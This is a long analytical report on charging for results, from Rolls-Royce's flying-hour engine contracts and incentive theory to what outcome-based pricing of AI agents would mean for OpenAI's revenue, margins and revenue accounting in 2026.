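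Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, nevertheless calls its pricing "value-based" and considers it better than that of older software companies, according to TBPN Digest's *Alex Karp on why Palantir's value-based model is winning* (2025). A price based on value can still be a flat fee, as with Friar's AI paralegal. The investment firm a16z also describes Palantir's pricing as fixed-fee in its essay *The Palantirization of Everything*.

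A customer on a fixed fee still has some protection if the software disappoints. Palantir runs "bootcamps" in which it builds working applications on a customer's own data within days, so the customer can see results before signing a large contract. Many of Palantir's contracts also let the customer cancel for any reason, after a notice period, and get back what it has prepaid for the remaining time. The customer can therefore leave if it thinks the software isn't worth the money, without having to agree with Palantir on a definition of success. It doesn't get a refund for the months before it decided to leave.

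Palantir places engineers with customers without having the low margins of a consulting firm. In 2025 it had revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 82%, within the range that Bessemer gives for ordinary software. The margin looks slightly higher because Palantir counts the cost of pilots as a sales expense. Palantir also has very large customers, and the top twenty paid an average of $93.9 million each. A seller with smaller customers would find it much harder to cover the cost of an engineer.

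### Paying for hours in the air

When an airline pays for each engine repair, the manufacturer gets more business if the engines break down. Morgan Lewis' *A Practical Guide to Aircraft Engine RPFH Agreements* (2024) explains that this could reduce the manufacturer's incentive to make engines reliable. In the 1960s Rolls-Royce began maintaining engines for a fixed rate per flying hour instead, a service it called "Power by the Hour".

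More than 90% of Rolls-Royce's Trent engines, which power large airliners, have long-term service agreements, according to Rolls-Royce's *Long-Term Service Agreements (LTSA) FAQs*. The airline pays for each hour an engine flies, and Rolls-Royce keeps the engine in good condition. The first agreement for a large engine typically lasts at least 12 years. The largest costs come from "shop visits", in which mechanics remove an engine from the aircraft and overhaul it.

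If the engine fails and the aircraft stays on the ground, Rolls-Royce earns nothing from that engine, but the airline owes the hourly rate even if the aircraft flies half empty. A flying hour is therefore closer to a completed task than to a business result such as higher ticket sales, and Rolls-Royce doesn't have to argue with the airline about why passengers stayed away.

In a simplified example from Rolls-Royce, an airline pays $1 million a year under a five-year contract. Rolls-Royce spends $100,000 a year on ongoing maintenance and $2 million on one shop visit, which leaves a profit of $2.5 million. A second $2 million visit would reduce the profit to $500,000. If Rolls-Royce instead charged for repairs at twice their cost, the second visit would raise its profit by $2 million.

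Rolls-Royce is spending £1 billion over four years so that its modern engines can stay on the aircraft 50% longer. Being paid by the flying hour gives it a reason to do this, but so does protecting its reputation, since airlines would buy fewer engines from a manufacturer known for poor reliability.

The rate depends on how the airline uses the engine, because things like flight length and take-off thrust affect how soon it needs a shop visit. Each contract therefore contains a grid of rates for different kinds of use. The rates also rise with inflation. About half of the contracts exclude parts with a fixed maximum life, and the airline pays for those separately. Rolls-Royce raised the prices of these parts by 12% in 2023 and by a similar amount in 2024, so an airline that pays for them separately still bears part of the risk of higher maintenance costs.

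### When the price is too low

Even with decades of experience, Rolls-Royce has misjudged some of these contracts. At the end of 2022, around 10% of its contracts for large engines were "onerous", meaning it expected to lose money on them. Rolls-Royce asked the airlines for better terms and could offer longer contracts or operational benefits in return. In 2023 it completed some of the negotiations and made progress in the rest, which let it release £385 million it had set aside for future losses.

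An airline signs such a contract partly to avoid unexpected maintenance bills, but a manufacturer that is losing money has a strong reason to renegotiate it. The airline can refuse, but it will probably need the manufacturer's help for many years, because other companies find it hard to maintain such complex engines equally well. A company that sells AI agents would usually have less bargaining power, because its customer could switch to a competitor more easily.

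### Did the engines become more reliable?

*Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) compared Rolls-Royce engines under flying-hour contracts with engines whose owners paid for each repair. It found that flying-hour contracts made engines 25% to 40% more reliable. A 2009 draft, which describes the data and method in detail, put the improvement at 10% to 25%.

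The draft covers 763 engines of five models, belonging to 62 customers, between July 2002 and July 2007. Nearly four-fifths of the engines had flying-hour contracts. The researchers measured reliability by the average number of flying hours between removals of an engine from its aircraft. They recorded 1,076 removals.

At first sight, the flying-hour contracts seemed to make engines less reliable:

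| Comparison | Flying hours between removals, compared with pay-per-repair |
|---|---|
| Simple averages (3,369 and 3,712 hours) | 343 fewer |
| Adjusted for the engine's model and age | 255 fewer |
| Also adjusted for customers' choice of contract | 790 more |

The last adjustment matters because customers chose their own contracts. An airline that expects to work its engines hard has more to gain from a fixed hourly rate, and its engines would need more repairs under either contract.

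The researchers corrected for this with two equations, estimated together. The first uses the engine model and the customer's fleet size to predict which contract the customer will choose. The median fleet was nine engines for customers with flying-hour contracts and two for the others. The second estimates the contract's effect on reliability, allowing for the possibility that unmeasured reasons for choosing a contract also affect how often an engine needs work. The results fit the warranty explanation, since customers who were more likely to choose a flying-hour contract than the first equation predicted also tended to have engines that needed to be removed more often.

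The study is decent evidence that flying-hour contracts improve reliability, but the size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers allowed for similarities between engines with the same owner, the 90% confidence interval for the 790-hour estimate ran from 32 to 1,548 hours. The method also assumes that fleet size affects reliability only through the choice of contract. If large airlines look after their engines better, the estimate is too high. The draft also leaves out engines that nobody removed during the five years, and has no data from before and after a customer changed contracts.

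Guajardo and colleagues found the improvement consistent with more frequent scheduled maintenance and with better work at each visit. Their draft had no price data, so they couldn't determine whether airlines paid more for the added reliability than it was worth.

Evidence from the military is weaker. SupplyChainBrain's *Putting Performance-based Contracting to the Test* reports that the US Defense Department has required suppliers since 2004 to accept contracts that pay for working equipment, but that most suppliers have preferred traditional contracts, which earn them more. A 2008 government review found mixed results and little data on costs.

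### The work that nobody measures

A contract can improve what it measures and still make the whole job worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why with a mathematical model of an employer and an employee. In their example, teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores have a reason to spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving students the answers to improve her performance rating.

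Even with only one task, a larger bonus isn't always better, because the employee's pay then depends more on luck. In a simple case of the model, the employer and the employee together gain:

benefit of the work − cost of the effort − ½ × *r* × *b*² × *v*

Here *r* is how much the employee dislikes risk, *b* is the bonus for each unit of measured output, and *v* is how much luck affects the measurement. Doubling the bonus quadruples the cost of risk. This is one reason to give a consultant 20% of the savings with a floor, rather than a much larger share with no floor.

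An employee with several tasks also has to decide how to divide limited attention among them, and a larger bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus should be. Sometimes a fixed wage is best, but only if the employee will make a reasonable effort without a bonus.

The same problem can arise when a company pays $1.50 for each conversation an AI agent resolves. In this invented example, the seller has one engineer to assign to either of two projects:

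| Project | Monthly effect | Seller's extra revenue | Company's gain after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve more conversations | 1,000 more resolutions, each saving $6 of staff time | $1,500 | $4,500 |
| Prevent wrong answers that people believe | 200 fewer, each costing the company $50 | None | $10,000 |

The seller earns nothing from the second project because the contract already counts those wrong answers as resolutions, so it will choose the first, even though the second is worth more to the company. Raising the fee to $3 would only make the first project more attractive. Under a flat fee, the seller could follow the company's priorities, but it would have little reason to do either project well apart from the hope of a renewal.

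Sellers can also change which customers they help. The engine study's draft cites 2003 research that found performance contracts gave drug and alcohol treatment providers an incentive to select less severe cases. An AI agent could similarly hand difficult conversations to employees quickly and concentrate on easy ones.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating tasks that are easy to measure from those that aren't, and giving them to different people. A company could pay per resolution for password resets and a flat fee for handling complaints. They also point out that rules can replace incentives where measurement is difficult. In aviation, a manufacturer paid by the flying hour might be tempted to keep a worn engine in service, but it has to comply with mandatory safety directives. Customer service mistakes, such as a wrong answer about a phone bill, rarely get that kind of scrutiny.

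### From engines to AI agents

In the engine contracts, the seller controls much of the quality, which makes them a good model for AI in one important respect. Rolls-Royce designs the engine, monitors it in flight and repairs it. An AI company has similar control over its agent, so being paid for results gives both sellers a reason to improve what they sell.

The grid of hourly rates would also work for AI, because success rates vary so much between tasks. Sierra already distinguishes easy resolutions from hard ones.

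Without such a grid, an AI seller could attract the wrong customers, much as flying-hour contracts attracted airlines whose engines needed more work. Suppose it offers a choice between 40 cents per attempt and $1 per success. A customer whose tasks succeed 80% of the time pays 50 cents per success under the first option, so it has no reason to choose the second. A customer whose tasks succeed 30% of the time would pay $1.33 per success under the first option, so it will prefer the second. The seller then earns an average of 30 cents for each attempt it would otherwise have sold for 40. The customers who pay per success would also have lower success rates than the others, even if the contract had made the agent better.

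The comparison is less useful when success depends on the customer. An airline also affects how quickly an engine wears out, but the contract can specify flight lengths and thrust, and the manufacturer can measure them. It is much harder to quantify out-of-date help articles, contradictory refund policies or a billing system that often goes offline. Any of these can make a good agent fail, and the seller may not be able to fix them.

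A contract could deal with the clearest cases by making the customer responsible for keeping certain systems available. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 conversations and resolves 600, and 100 of the 400 failures happen while the customer's billing system is offline. The customer could pay $1 for each resolution and 40 cents for each of those 100 attempts, for a total of $640. The seller would earn nothing for the other 300 failures, including those caused by the customer's confusing refund policy.

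## What charging by results would do to OpenAI's revenue and margins

OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026. No published figure shows how much of that comes from charging by results, but the share is almost certainly tiny, because the only reported deals involve some large customers and work such as customer support. Charging by results for that kind of work could be much more profitable than selling tokens. However, OpenAI would need an enormous amount of it to change its finances, and competitors would probably take away much of the extra profit.

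### Revenue and losses in late 2026

Annualized revenue was also about $50 billion two months earlier, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that this was about 20% below what OpenAI had expected and well below a figure that had circulated until October. Forlini partly attributes the stall to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but OpenAI released that model on 17 November, so its reception can't explain why revenue was flat in October.

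Growth had been fast until then. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits newer models and business products, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also credits "aggressive price cuts". The table uses figures from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
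|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including that pay brings the loss to $13.5 billion, which matches the operating loss that Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) reports. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, though this may not all be cash.

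中财网's *OpenAI IPO前弃用户指标 全力以收入为北极星* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion this year and $105 billion next year. The $35 billion forecast fits the quarterly results. Reaching $105 billion would require revenue to triple, and if annualized revenue stayed at $50 billion, OpenAI would earn less than half of next year's forecast.

Businesses now bring OpenAI more revenue than consumers do. The two were roughly even by the middle of the year, and Hu reports that business revenue then grew by 32% from June to July, compared with 20% for annualized revenue as a whole. This implies that consumer revenue grew by only about 8%. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that business customers provided the bulk of revenue (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Business revenue doubled in the third quarter, so if OpenAI's total was about $30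 billion a year in June, with about half of it from businesses, they would have accounted for about $30 billion of the $50 billion in September, or 60%.

On 3 December Brockman told staff in a memo that OpenAI's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue" instead of weekly users. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* that the term means the present value of future sales, so a dollar counts for less the later it arrives. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, a summary of Bloomberg's report, that staff should plan around six months rather than two years.

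Charging by results suits support deals much better than drug royalties. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a fee paid after 90 days loses about 2% of its value, while one paid after 12 years loses 68%. Still, Brockman said OpenAI would continue with long-term bets such as drug development.

Revenue is a risky target for anyone negotiating a price per result because it doesn't include costs. If an agent succeeds too rarely to cover its costs, more conversations raise both revenue and losses. Intercom accepted such losses when it launched Fin, but it was trying to improve the agent, not to meet a revenue target before a stock market listing.

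### How much revenue could move

Few software companies have gone all the way to outcome-based pricing. The consulting firm AlixPartners examined 65 for *Outcome-based software pricing* and found four that had, all in customer service. At eight others, the seller and the customer shared the risk that the software wouldn't perform, and at the remaining 53 the customer bore it. Seven of the nine companies with more than $5 billion in annual revenue were among the 53, while the sellers willing to bear the risk mostly had revenue below $1 billion. The study relied on filings, announcements and published prices, so it would have missed private contracts like OpenAI's.

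The four companies' products had two things in common. Each task either succeeded or failed, and customers could compare the price with the cost of an employee doing the same work. AlixPartners gives code as a counterexample, because it may or may not be correct or valuable to the person who asked for it. A lot of what OpenAI sells doesn't fit this pattern. Codex, its coding tool, had 25 million users by September, and OpenAI would probably have to offer something like Cognition's guarantee to tie that revenue to results.

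Customer support alone is too small a business to make much difference to OpenAI's revenue. Sierra has annualized revenue of more than $400 million, and Fin seems to earn about $100 million a year. A business as large as both combined would bring in 1% of OpenAI's current annualized revenue. To reach 10% at 99 cents per resolution, OpenAI would need about 97 million resolutions a week, nearly 50 times Fin's weekly total in March.

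Some of that revenue would also replace token sales. Suppose a customer pays 40 cents in tokens for each attempt, and 60% of attempts succeed. If it switches to paying 99 cents per success, OpenAI's revenue per attempt rises from 40 cents to 59 cents. A $500 million business made up entirely of such customers would add only about $163 million to OpenAI's revenue.

### What buyers say they want

The research firm Futurum published two results in 2026 that seem to contradict each other. In July it reported that 70% of business buyers favoured paying by consumption or by outcome, and that 27% favoured outcomes alone, nearly double the share a year earlier. But in August, *The Pricing Split* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) reported that buyers of AI preferred to pay per seat.

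| Preferred pricing | Core software | AI billed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Per seat | 12.6% | 42.3% |
| Consumption | 28.9% | 36.6% |
| Outcome | 22.2% | 21.1% |

The 70% describes buyers' preferences overall. The 42.3% covers only buyers whose suppliers charge separately for generative AI, and concerns only that charge. Kirkpatrick's explanation is that companies have a decade of experience with the cost of ordinary software, so they can negotiate more adventurous terms for it. AI bills are new and volatile, and a fixed fee per seat caps them.

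The table somewhat exaggerates the difference between core software and AI. Kirkpatrick writes that buyers ranked five pricing models in both cases, but the three AI figures add up to 100% and the three core software figures to only 64%, so buyers may have had fewer options for AI. If only these three models are counted, support for seats is about 20% for core software, still less than half the figure for AI, and support for outcome pricing is about 35% for core software and 21% for AI.

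About a fifth of the companies that receive a separate AI bill would choose to pay by results. That is enough demand to justify offering the option but not imposing it on everyone, and it is consistent with the objections Altman heard when OpenAI considered replacing token prices with a price per task.

Small and very large companies are the most interested in outcome pricing for AI. According to Kirkpatrick, small companies can't afford a fixed AI bill in a slow quarter, while very large ones have the bargaining power to demand outcome pricing and the data teams to audit the results. OpenAI's reported deals are with large customers, which would make sense for those reasons.

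Kirkpatrick also looked at customers' spending plans, using a score that subtracts the share cutting back from the share spending more. In July 2026 Zendesk scored –1.7% and Intercom –11.1%, compared with 19% for Salesforce and 42.8% for ServiceNow, which mix pricing methods. These scores are weak evidence against outcome pricing because they cover everything a company sells, including the seats that Zendesk and Intercom still offer, and Intercom's came from fewer than 50 responses. Kirkpatrick doesn't attribute the gap to pricing.

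### The margin on a resolved conversation

The table assumes that OpenAI charges Fin's price of 99 cents per resolution and uses 40 cents of Astra tokens on each attempt. The last row instead assumes that the cost of an attempt falls by 80%, as it would if OpenAI could switch to Sol and still resolve as many conversations.

| Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Left from 99 cents | Margin |
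|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 cents | 67 cents | 32 cents | 33% |
| 76% | 40 cents | 53 cents | 46 cents | 47% |
| 76% | 8 cents | 11 cents | 88 cents | 89% |

Sierra buys models from others, so it has to pay token prices. The 40 cents is OpenAI's own price for the tokens, which presumably cost less to produce. The 32 cents is therefore how much more OpenAI would make than if it sold the same tokens to someone else.

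If the tokens for each attempt cost OpenAI 20 cents to produce (an invented figure), selling them at list price would earn it a profit of 20 cents per attempt. Charging 99 cents per success would earn it 39 cents per attempt at a 60% success rate and 55 cents at 76%. At 35%, it would earn about 15 cents, less than it would from selling the tokens. The success rate would have to be just over 40% for charging by results to earn more than selling tokens.

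The two methods also reward different kinds of efficiency. If OpenAI produces each token more cheaply, it keeps the saving under either method until it cuts its prices. Friar wrote in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped rewrite the software that runs OpenAI's models, reducing the cost of serving customers by 20%. OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, may reduce that cost further. In tests Friar described in September, the chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt at its peak as the commercial systems it was compared with.

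If OpenAI finds a way to do the same task with fewer tokens, a customer who pays by the token gets the saving immediately. Friar cites changes to how Sol keeps track of its earlier reasoning, which raised its score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark, from 13.3% to 38.3% while it wrote a sixth as many tokens. A customer paying by the token would have received much better work, and its bill for output would have fallen by more than 80%. With a fixed fee per solved puzzle, OpenAI's revenue would have nearly tripled, if the score is a fair guide to the number solved.

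Support conversations would benefit less from such a change. In the example, 30 of the 40 cents pay for what the model reads, so a model that wrote a sixth as much would save only about 8 cents.

Charging by results also gives OpenAI a reason to spend less on things the customer values, such as speed. OpenAI sells a fast mode for Sol that is up to 2.5 times as quick and costs twice as much. Someone waiting for help would appreciate the speed, but OpenAI would earn the same 99 cents for a slow answer. A customer that cares about speed would need to put a maximum response time in the contract.

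### The Luna price cut

Another advantage of token pricing is that a price cut can raise revenue by increasing usage. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. By early September usage had risen roughly tenfold, which Friar attributed partly to the lower price. Ten times the usage at a fifth of the price would roughly double revenue, provided the mix of input and output tokens stayed the same.

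Doubling revenue didn't necessarily increase profit, because OpenAI had to process ten times as many tokens. The result depends on what those tokens cost to produce, which OpenAI hasn't published. For every $100 of revenue before the cut, the possibilities include:

| Computing cost, as a share of the old price | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $95 | $150 |
| 10% | $90 | $100 |
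| 15% | $85 | $50 |
| 20% | $80 | $0 |

The price cut raised profit only if computing cost less than about 11% of the old price. Some of the new usage may have come from customers who had been using Terra, the next model up. Terra costs ten times as much per token as Luna, so OpenAI lost 90% of the revenue on any work that moved to Luna.

If customers had been paying by results, OpenAI could have kept the whole benefit of a cheaper model. A conversation in which Luna reads 30,000 tokens and writes 2,000 used to cost 4.2 cents and now costs 0.84 cents. A customer paying 99 cents per resolution would still have paid 99 cents, and so would have had no reason to use Luna more. A company might want an AI to sort every incoming email if that costs one cent per email, but not if it costs four. OpenAI would give up that growth if it kept its price per result fixed while its costs fell.

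### How competition would erode the gain

In the earlier examples, an employee costs $6 per conversation. If Astra resolves 60% of conversations, any fee between 67 cents and $6 per success leaves both OpenAI and the customer better off than if the customer used only employees. Competition determines where the price falls in that range. Published and estimated prices are already near the bottom of that range, from 50 cents at HubSpot to about $1.50 at Zendesk and Sierra.

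OpenAI makes it easier for competitors to charge so little, because any software company can buy Luna's tokens for less than a cent per attempt. Even if Luna resolved only 30% of conversations, the tokens would cost less than 3 cents per resolution, and a fee of 50 cents would leave plenty to pay engineers and salespeople. If OpenAI had to match that fee, it would lose 17 cents per success in the first row of the margin table and earn 39 cents, instead of 88, in the last.

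Like Sierra, OpenAI would keep a cost saving only until its customers negotiated lower prices, but the saving could still be worth a lot. Suppose a customer on a one-year contract has a million resolutions a month, and OpenAI's cost per success falls from 53 cents to 11 cents halfway through the year. OpenAI would gain about $2.5 million over the remaining six months.

A higher success rate would give OpenAI more lasting protection. If a competitor resolves 66% of conversations at 50 cents each and OpenAI resolves 76%, the customer would save enough on employees that OpenAI could charge up to $1.22 per resolution and still cost less overall. That 72-cent difference is far more than OpenAI could save on computing. But OpenAI would have to show that its agent resolves more of the customer's own conversations.

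The other large AI developers could also enter this market. Anthropic's published enterprise plan charges for seats and usage, but as with OpenAI, the published prices don't show the terms of private deals. Anthropic could better afford a price war than OpenAI. It had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, compared with OpenAI's –109%, though the two companies count revenue differently.

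### Forecasts and computing bills

Revenue from per-seat pricing is easy to forecast. With usage-based pricing, OpenAI has to predict how much customers will use its models, and with outcome-based pricing it also has to predict how often the models will succeed. Verdantix's *OpenAI Trials Outcome-Based Pricing, But SaaS Vendors Need To Be Wary* (2026) lists this forecasting difficulty among the risks for sellers.

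Errors in the predicted success rate affect profit even more than revenue. At a price of 99 cents per success and a token cost of 40 cents per attempt, a success rate of 55% instead of the expected 60% would reduce revenue by 8% and the amount left after token costs by about 26%.

Some of these errors would cancel out across many customers, but a faulty model update could lower every customer's success rate on the same day.

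On the other hand, outcome-based revenue would depend less on whether customers like each new model. GPT-6.2 attracted 5.9% of API spending, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage, according to 虎嗅网. Customers who pay by the token choose their model and can switch to a competitor's. If they had paid per resolution, OpenAI could have kept its agents on the older model.

OpenAI's annualized revenue already includes a forecast. Landymore describes it as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. To include fees for results, OpenAI would also have to assume a success rate for the rest of the year, and investors would find the total even harder to check.

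The computing bills are much less flexible. OpenAI has to plan data centres years before it needs them, as Friar acknowledged in July, and it pays for that capacity whether or not its agents succeed. The cost of a failed attempt therefore depends on how busy the data centres are. When they are full, a failed attempt uses tokens that another customer would have bought for 40 cents. When some capacity is idle, the same attempt costs little more than the electricity, and OpenAI can afford contracts with a low success rate.

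Revenue 20% below expectations suggests that OpenAI may have more spare capacity than it planned for. But Brockman's memo suggests otherwise, because he told staff that using computing more efficiently would free more of it to earn revenue, which would matter little if much of it were idle. Signing multi-year contracts that look profitable only because of spare capacity is also risky, since OpenAI could end up turning away customers who would have paid for every token.

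### Customers who are hard to serve

Verdantix warns that complex systems, badly defined business rules and large requests for data can greatly raise an agent's computing costs. Under outcome-based pricing, OpenAI would bear those costs, and one expensive customer could use up much of the profit from another.

Suppose two customers each send OpenAI 100,000 conversations and pay 99 cents per resolution. The first has accurate help articles, so each attempt costs OpenAI 40 cents and 76% of attempts succeed. The second has three contradictory refund policies. The agent reads all of them, which raises the cost of each attempt to 60 cents, and only 45% succeed. OpenAI makes about $35,200 from the first customer and loses about $15,500 on the second.

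OpenAI could test the agent on a sample of old conversations before quoting a price. It could also charge separately for sorting out the refund policies, or accept only well-prepared customers, as Cognition does for its guarantee. All of these take time, and outcome-based contracts are already slow to negotiate. Verdantix expects the customer's finance and legal departments to get involved, because the two sides have to agree on what counts as success and how to track it. A company that plans six months ahead would have trouble accommodating a deal that takes four months to sign.

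The extra work gives OpenAI, like Sierra, a reason to prefer large customers. At a margin of 32 cents per resolution, OpenAI would need more than 64,000 resolutions a month from a customer to cover one engineer who costs $250,000 a year.

### Competing with its own customers

OpenAI also earns money from software companies, such as Sierra, that build agents on its models. When one of Sierra's agents fails to resolve a conversation, Sierra still pays OpenAI for the tokens.

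OpenAI could earn 59 cents per attempt instead of 40 by selling resolved conversations directly, assuming the prices above and a 60% success rate. It would gain 19 cents on each attempt it took over from a software company, and lose 40 cents on each attempt that an annoyed software company moved to another supplier. Its revenue would therefore fall if it lost more than about one attempt for every two it took over. Counting the cost of engineers and salespeople would lower that limit.

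Software companies can leave OpenAI fairly easily, as Fin did. Sierra already combines several suppliers' models, so it could shift work away from OpenAI without rebuilding its product.

OpenAI seems aware of the danger, at least in coding. It had decided to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Codex, but 虎嗅网 reports that it has since reversed the decision. It has also expanded its partnership with Salesforce, which now owns Fin. If OpenAI offers more companies a price per resolved conversation, it will compete with Salesforce for the same contracts.

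## How fees tied to results are recorded as revenue

A company that charges by results has to decide when it has earned the money. The timing depends on the wording of its contracts, so two sellers with the same prices and success rates can report different revenue for the same quarter. Investors will have to understand these differences if OpenAI goes public while charging for AI by results.

OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In August Friar told staff the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held, as Dina reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). The latest report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (1 December), names no source. It also says OpenAI is seeking up to $20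 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September OpenAI had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

### Four kinds of contract

Under the accounting standard ASC 606, American companies record revenue as they deliver what they promised, which may be long before or after the customer pays. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* (June 2026) applies the standard to AI agents and describes four ways to charge for results, which a contract can combine.

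| Form | What the customer pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per success | A set amount each time the agent succeeds | Fin's 99 cents per resolution |
| Fee that varies with the success rate | More for periods in which the agent succeeds more often | $15,000 for a month at 74%, $12,000 for a month at 62% |
| Fixed fee with adjustments | A base fee, with a refund for poor results or a bonus for good ones | $100,000 a year, less $20,000 if the success rate is below 60% |
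| Prepaid successes | A sum in advance, which only successes use up | $5 million for 250,000 resolved refund cases |

Cognition's guarantee is closest to a fixed fee with refunds, although its customers pay by usage and get credits instead of cash.

### Access or a set number of successes

The seller's main decision is whether it has promised continuous access to the agent or a set number of successes. If it promised access, it normally records revenue evenly over the contract; if it promised successes, it records revenue as each one occurs.

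Whether a contract promises access or a set number of successes depends on more than the price, and no single sign is decisive. Deloitte lists several signs of a promise of access: the contract sets no volume, the seller has to keep the service running however much the customer uses it, and demand comes mainly from the customer's own customers. Signs of a set number include a right to carry unused successes into a later period and a need to place a new order once they run out.

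In Deloitte's example of a contract for a set number of results, an online shop pays $5 million in advance for an agent to resolve 250,000 refund cases, or $20 per case. The figures are illustrative, and the price is far above what Fin and Zendesk charge. The seller records $20 in revenue each time the agent resolves a case from start to finish without a human. Failed attempts don't reduce the shop's prepaid balance.

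The table uses invented case numbers to show the first three months if the agent starts slowly. The last column shows the revenue the seller would record if the same $5 million had bought a year of unlimited access.

| Month | Cases resolved | Revenue from a set number of successes | Revenue from a year's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10,000 | $200,000 | $417,000 |
| February | 15,000 | $300,000 | $417,000 |
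| March | 20,000 | $400,000 | $417,000 |
| Total | 45,000 | $900,000 | $1.25 million |

The seller has had the full $5 million since January in both cases. Under the contract for successes, it still owes the shop $4.1 million of work at the end of March and records that amount as a liability.

The shop in this example can carry over unused cases. If they expired instead, and the seller expected the shop to use only 200,000, the seller could generally spread the $5 million over those 200,000 and record $25 in revenue for each. Accountants call the unused cases "breakage".

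Another of Deloitte's examples combines a fee for access with a fee per success. A retailer pays $1 million a year for an agent that watches its website for fraud, plus $3 for each fraudulent attempt the agent blocks. The contract doesn't limit the number of attempts, which depends on criminals and not on the retailer's purchasing decisions. The seller has therefore promised access to the agent. It records about $83,000 of the annual fee each month, and each $3 fee when the agent blocks an attempt. If the agent blocks 20,000 attempts in March, the seller records about $143,000 that month.

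OpenAI's reported support deals may well count as access too, because the people asking for help determine how much work the agent does. If a customer pays only a constant fee per success and OpenAI can bill each success as it happens, it may be able to record as revenue whatever it is entitled to bill. A fixed fee, a substantial minimum or a changing price would probably rule out this shortcut. OpenAI would then have to show that each month's success fees belong to that month, as the seller does in the fraud example.

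Deloitte also gives an example of a setup fee, in which a customer with a two-year contract pays $250,000 for the seller to train the agent on old support tickets before launch. Because the seller does this work on its own systems and the customer can't use the result until the agent is running, the training is not a separate service. The seller therefore can't record the fee as revenue when the training ends, and would normally spread it over the period in which the customer uses the agent. Work on the customer's own systems might count as a separate service, and the seller could then record the revenue from it sooner.

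### When the seller has to estimate

Deloitte describes a contract whose fee depends on the share of eligible refund requests that the agent resolves each month. The seller gets $18,000 for a month at 80% or more, $15,000 for 70–79%, $12,000 for 60–69% and nothing below 60%. Because the calculation starts again every month, the seller can record each month's fee once it knows the result. Fees that depend on a whole year's performance are harder to record.

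If the fee instead depends on the success rate for the whole year, no part of it belongs to a particular month. The seller has to estimate the year's fee, spread it over the year and update the estimate in each reporting period. The estimate can include only revenue that the seller is unlikely to have to reverse later.

Suppose the yearly contract pays 12 times the monthly amounts. The agent resolves 74% of requests from January to June, and the seller expects this to continue. In July a faulty update lowers the rate to 62%. The seller now expects it to stay there, which would make the yearly rate 68%.

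| Period | Success rate | Revenue, monthly contract | Revenue, yearly contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June, each month | 74% | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| July | 62% | $12,000 | –$6,000 |
| August to December, each month | 62% | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Whole year | 68% | $162,000 | $144,000 |

Under the yearly contract, July's revenue is negative because the seller has already recorded $90,000 but should have recorded only $84,000 by the end of that month. A more cautious seller might have assumed a rate in the 60s from the start and recorded $12,000 a month. If the agent had then stayed at 74% all year and the seller had updated its estimate only in December, it would have recorded $48,000 that month, which investors could mistake for sudden growth.

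Volume discounts and bundles can cause the same difficulty. If a customer pays $1 for each of its first million resolutions and 80 cents after that, the price in November depends on how many resolutions the customer bought earlier in the year. Deloitte warns that a seller may also have to estimate its fees if it discounts one agent because it expects the customer to use others. Large customers often negotiate both kinds of discount, so OpenAI would probably face this difficulty.

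### Vague definitions of success

A seller can record a success fee when the success occurs only if the contract makes clear what counts as a success. Deloitte suggests specifying, for example, that the agent must finish without human help, that the result must meet a quality standard, or that it must not be reversed within a set time. If the definition is too vague to connect the fee to a specific result, the seller may have to estimate the whole year's fees.

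Even a detailed definition can leave gaps. Deloitte's scale sets a fee of $15,000 for a success rate "between 70 percent and 79 percent" and $18,000 from 80%, so a month at 79.5% fits neither. The fee also depends on which requests are eligible. If the agent resolves 660 of 1,000 requests, the success rate is 66% and the fee is $12,000. If the contract excludes 100 of the failures because the customer's data was missing, the rate rises to 73% and the fee to $15,000.

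A long wait before a result counts creates another problem. If a company pays for a saved subscriber only after 90 days, the seller would have to publish its financial results for the year before learning in March how many of its December conversations succeeded.

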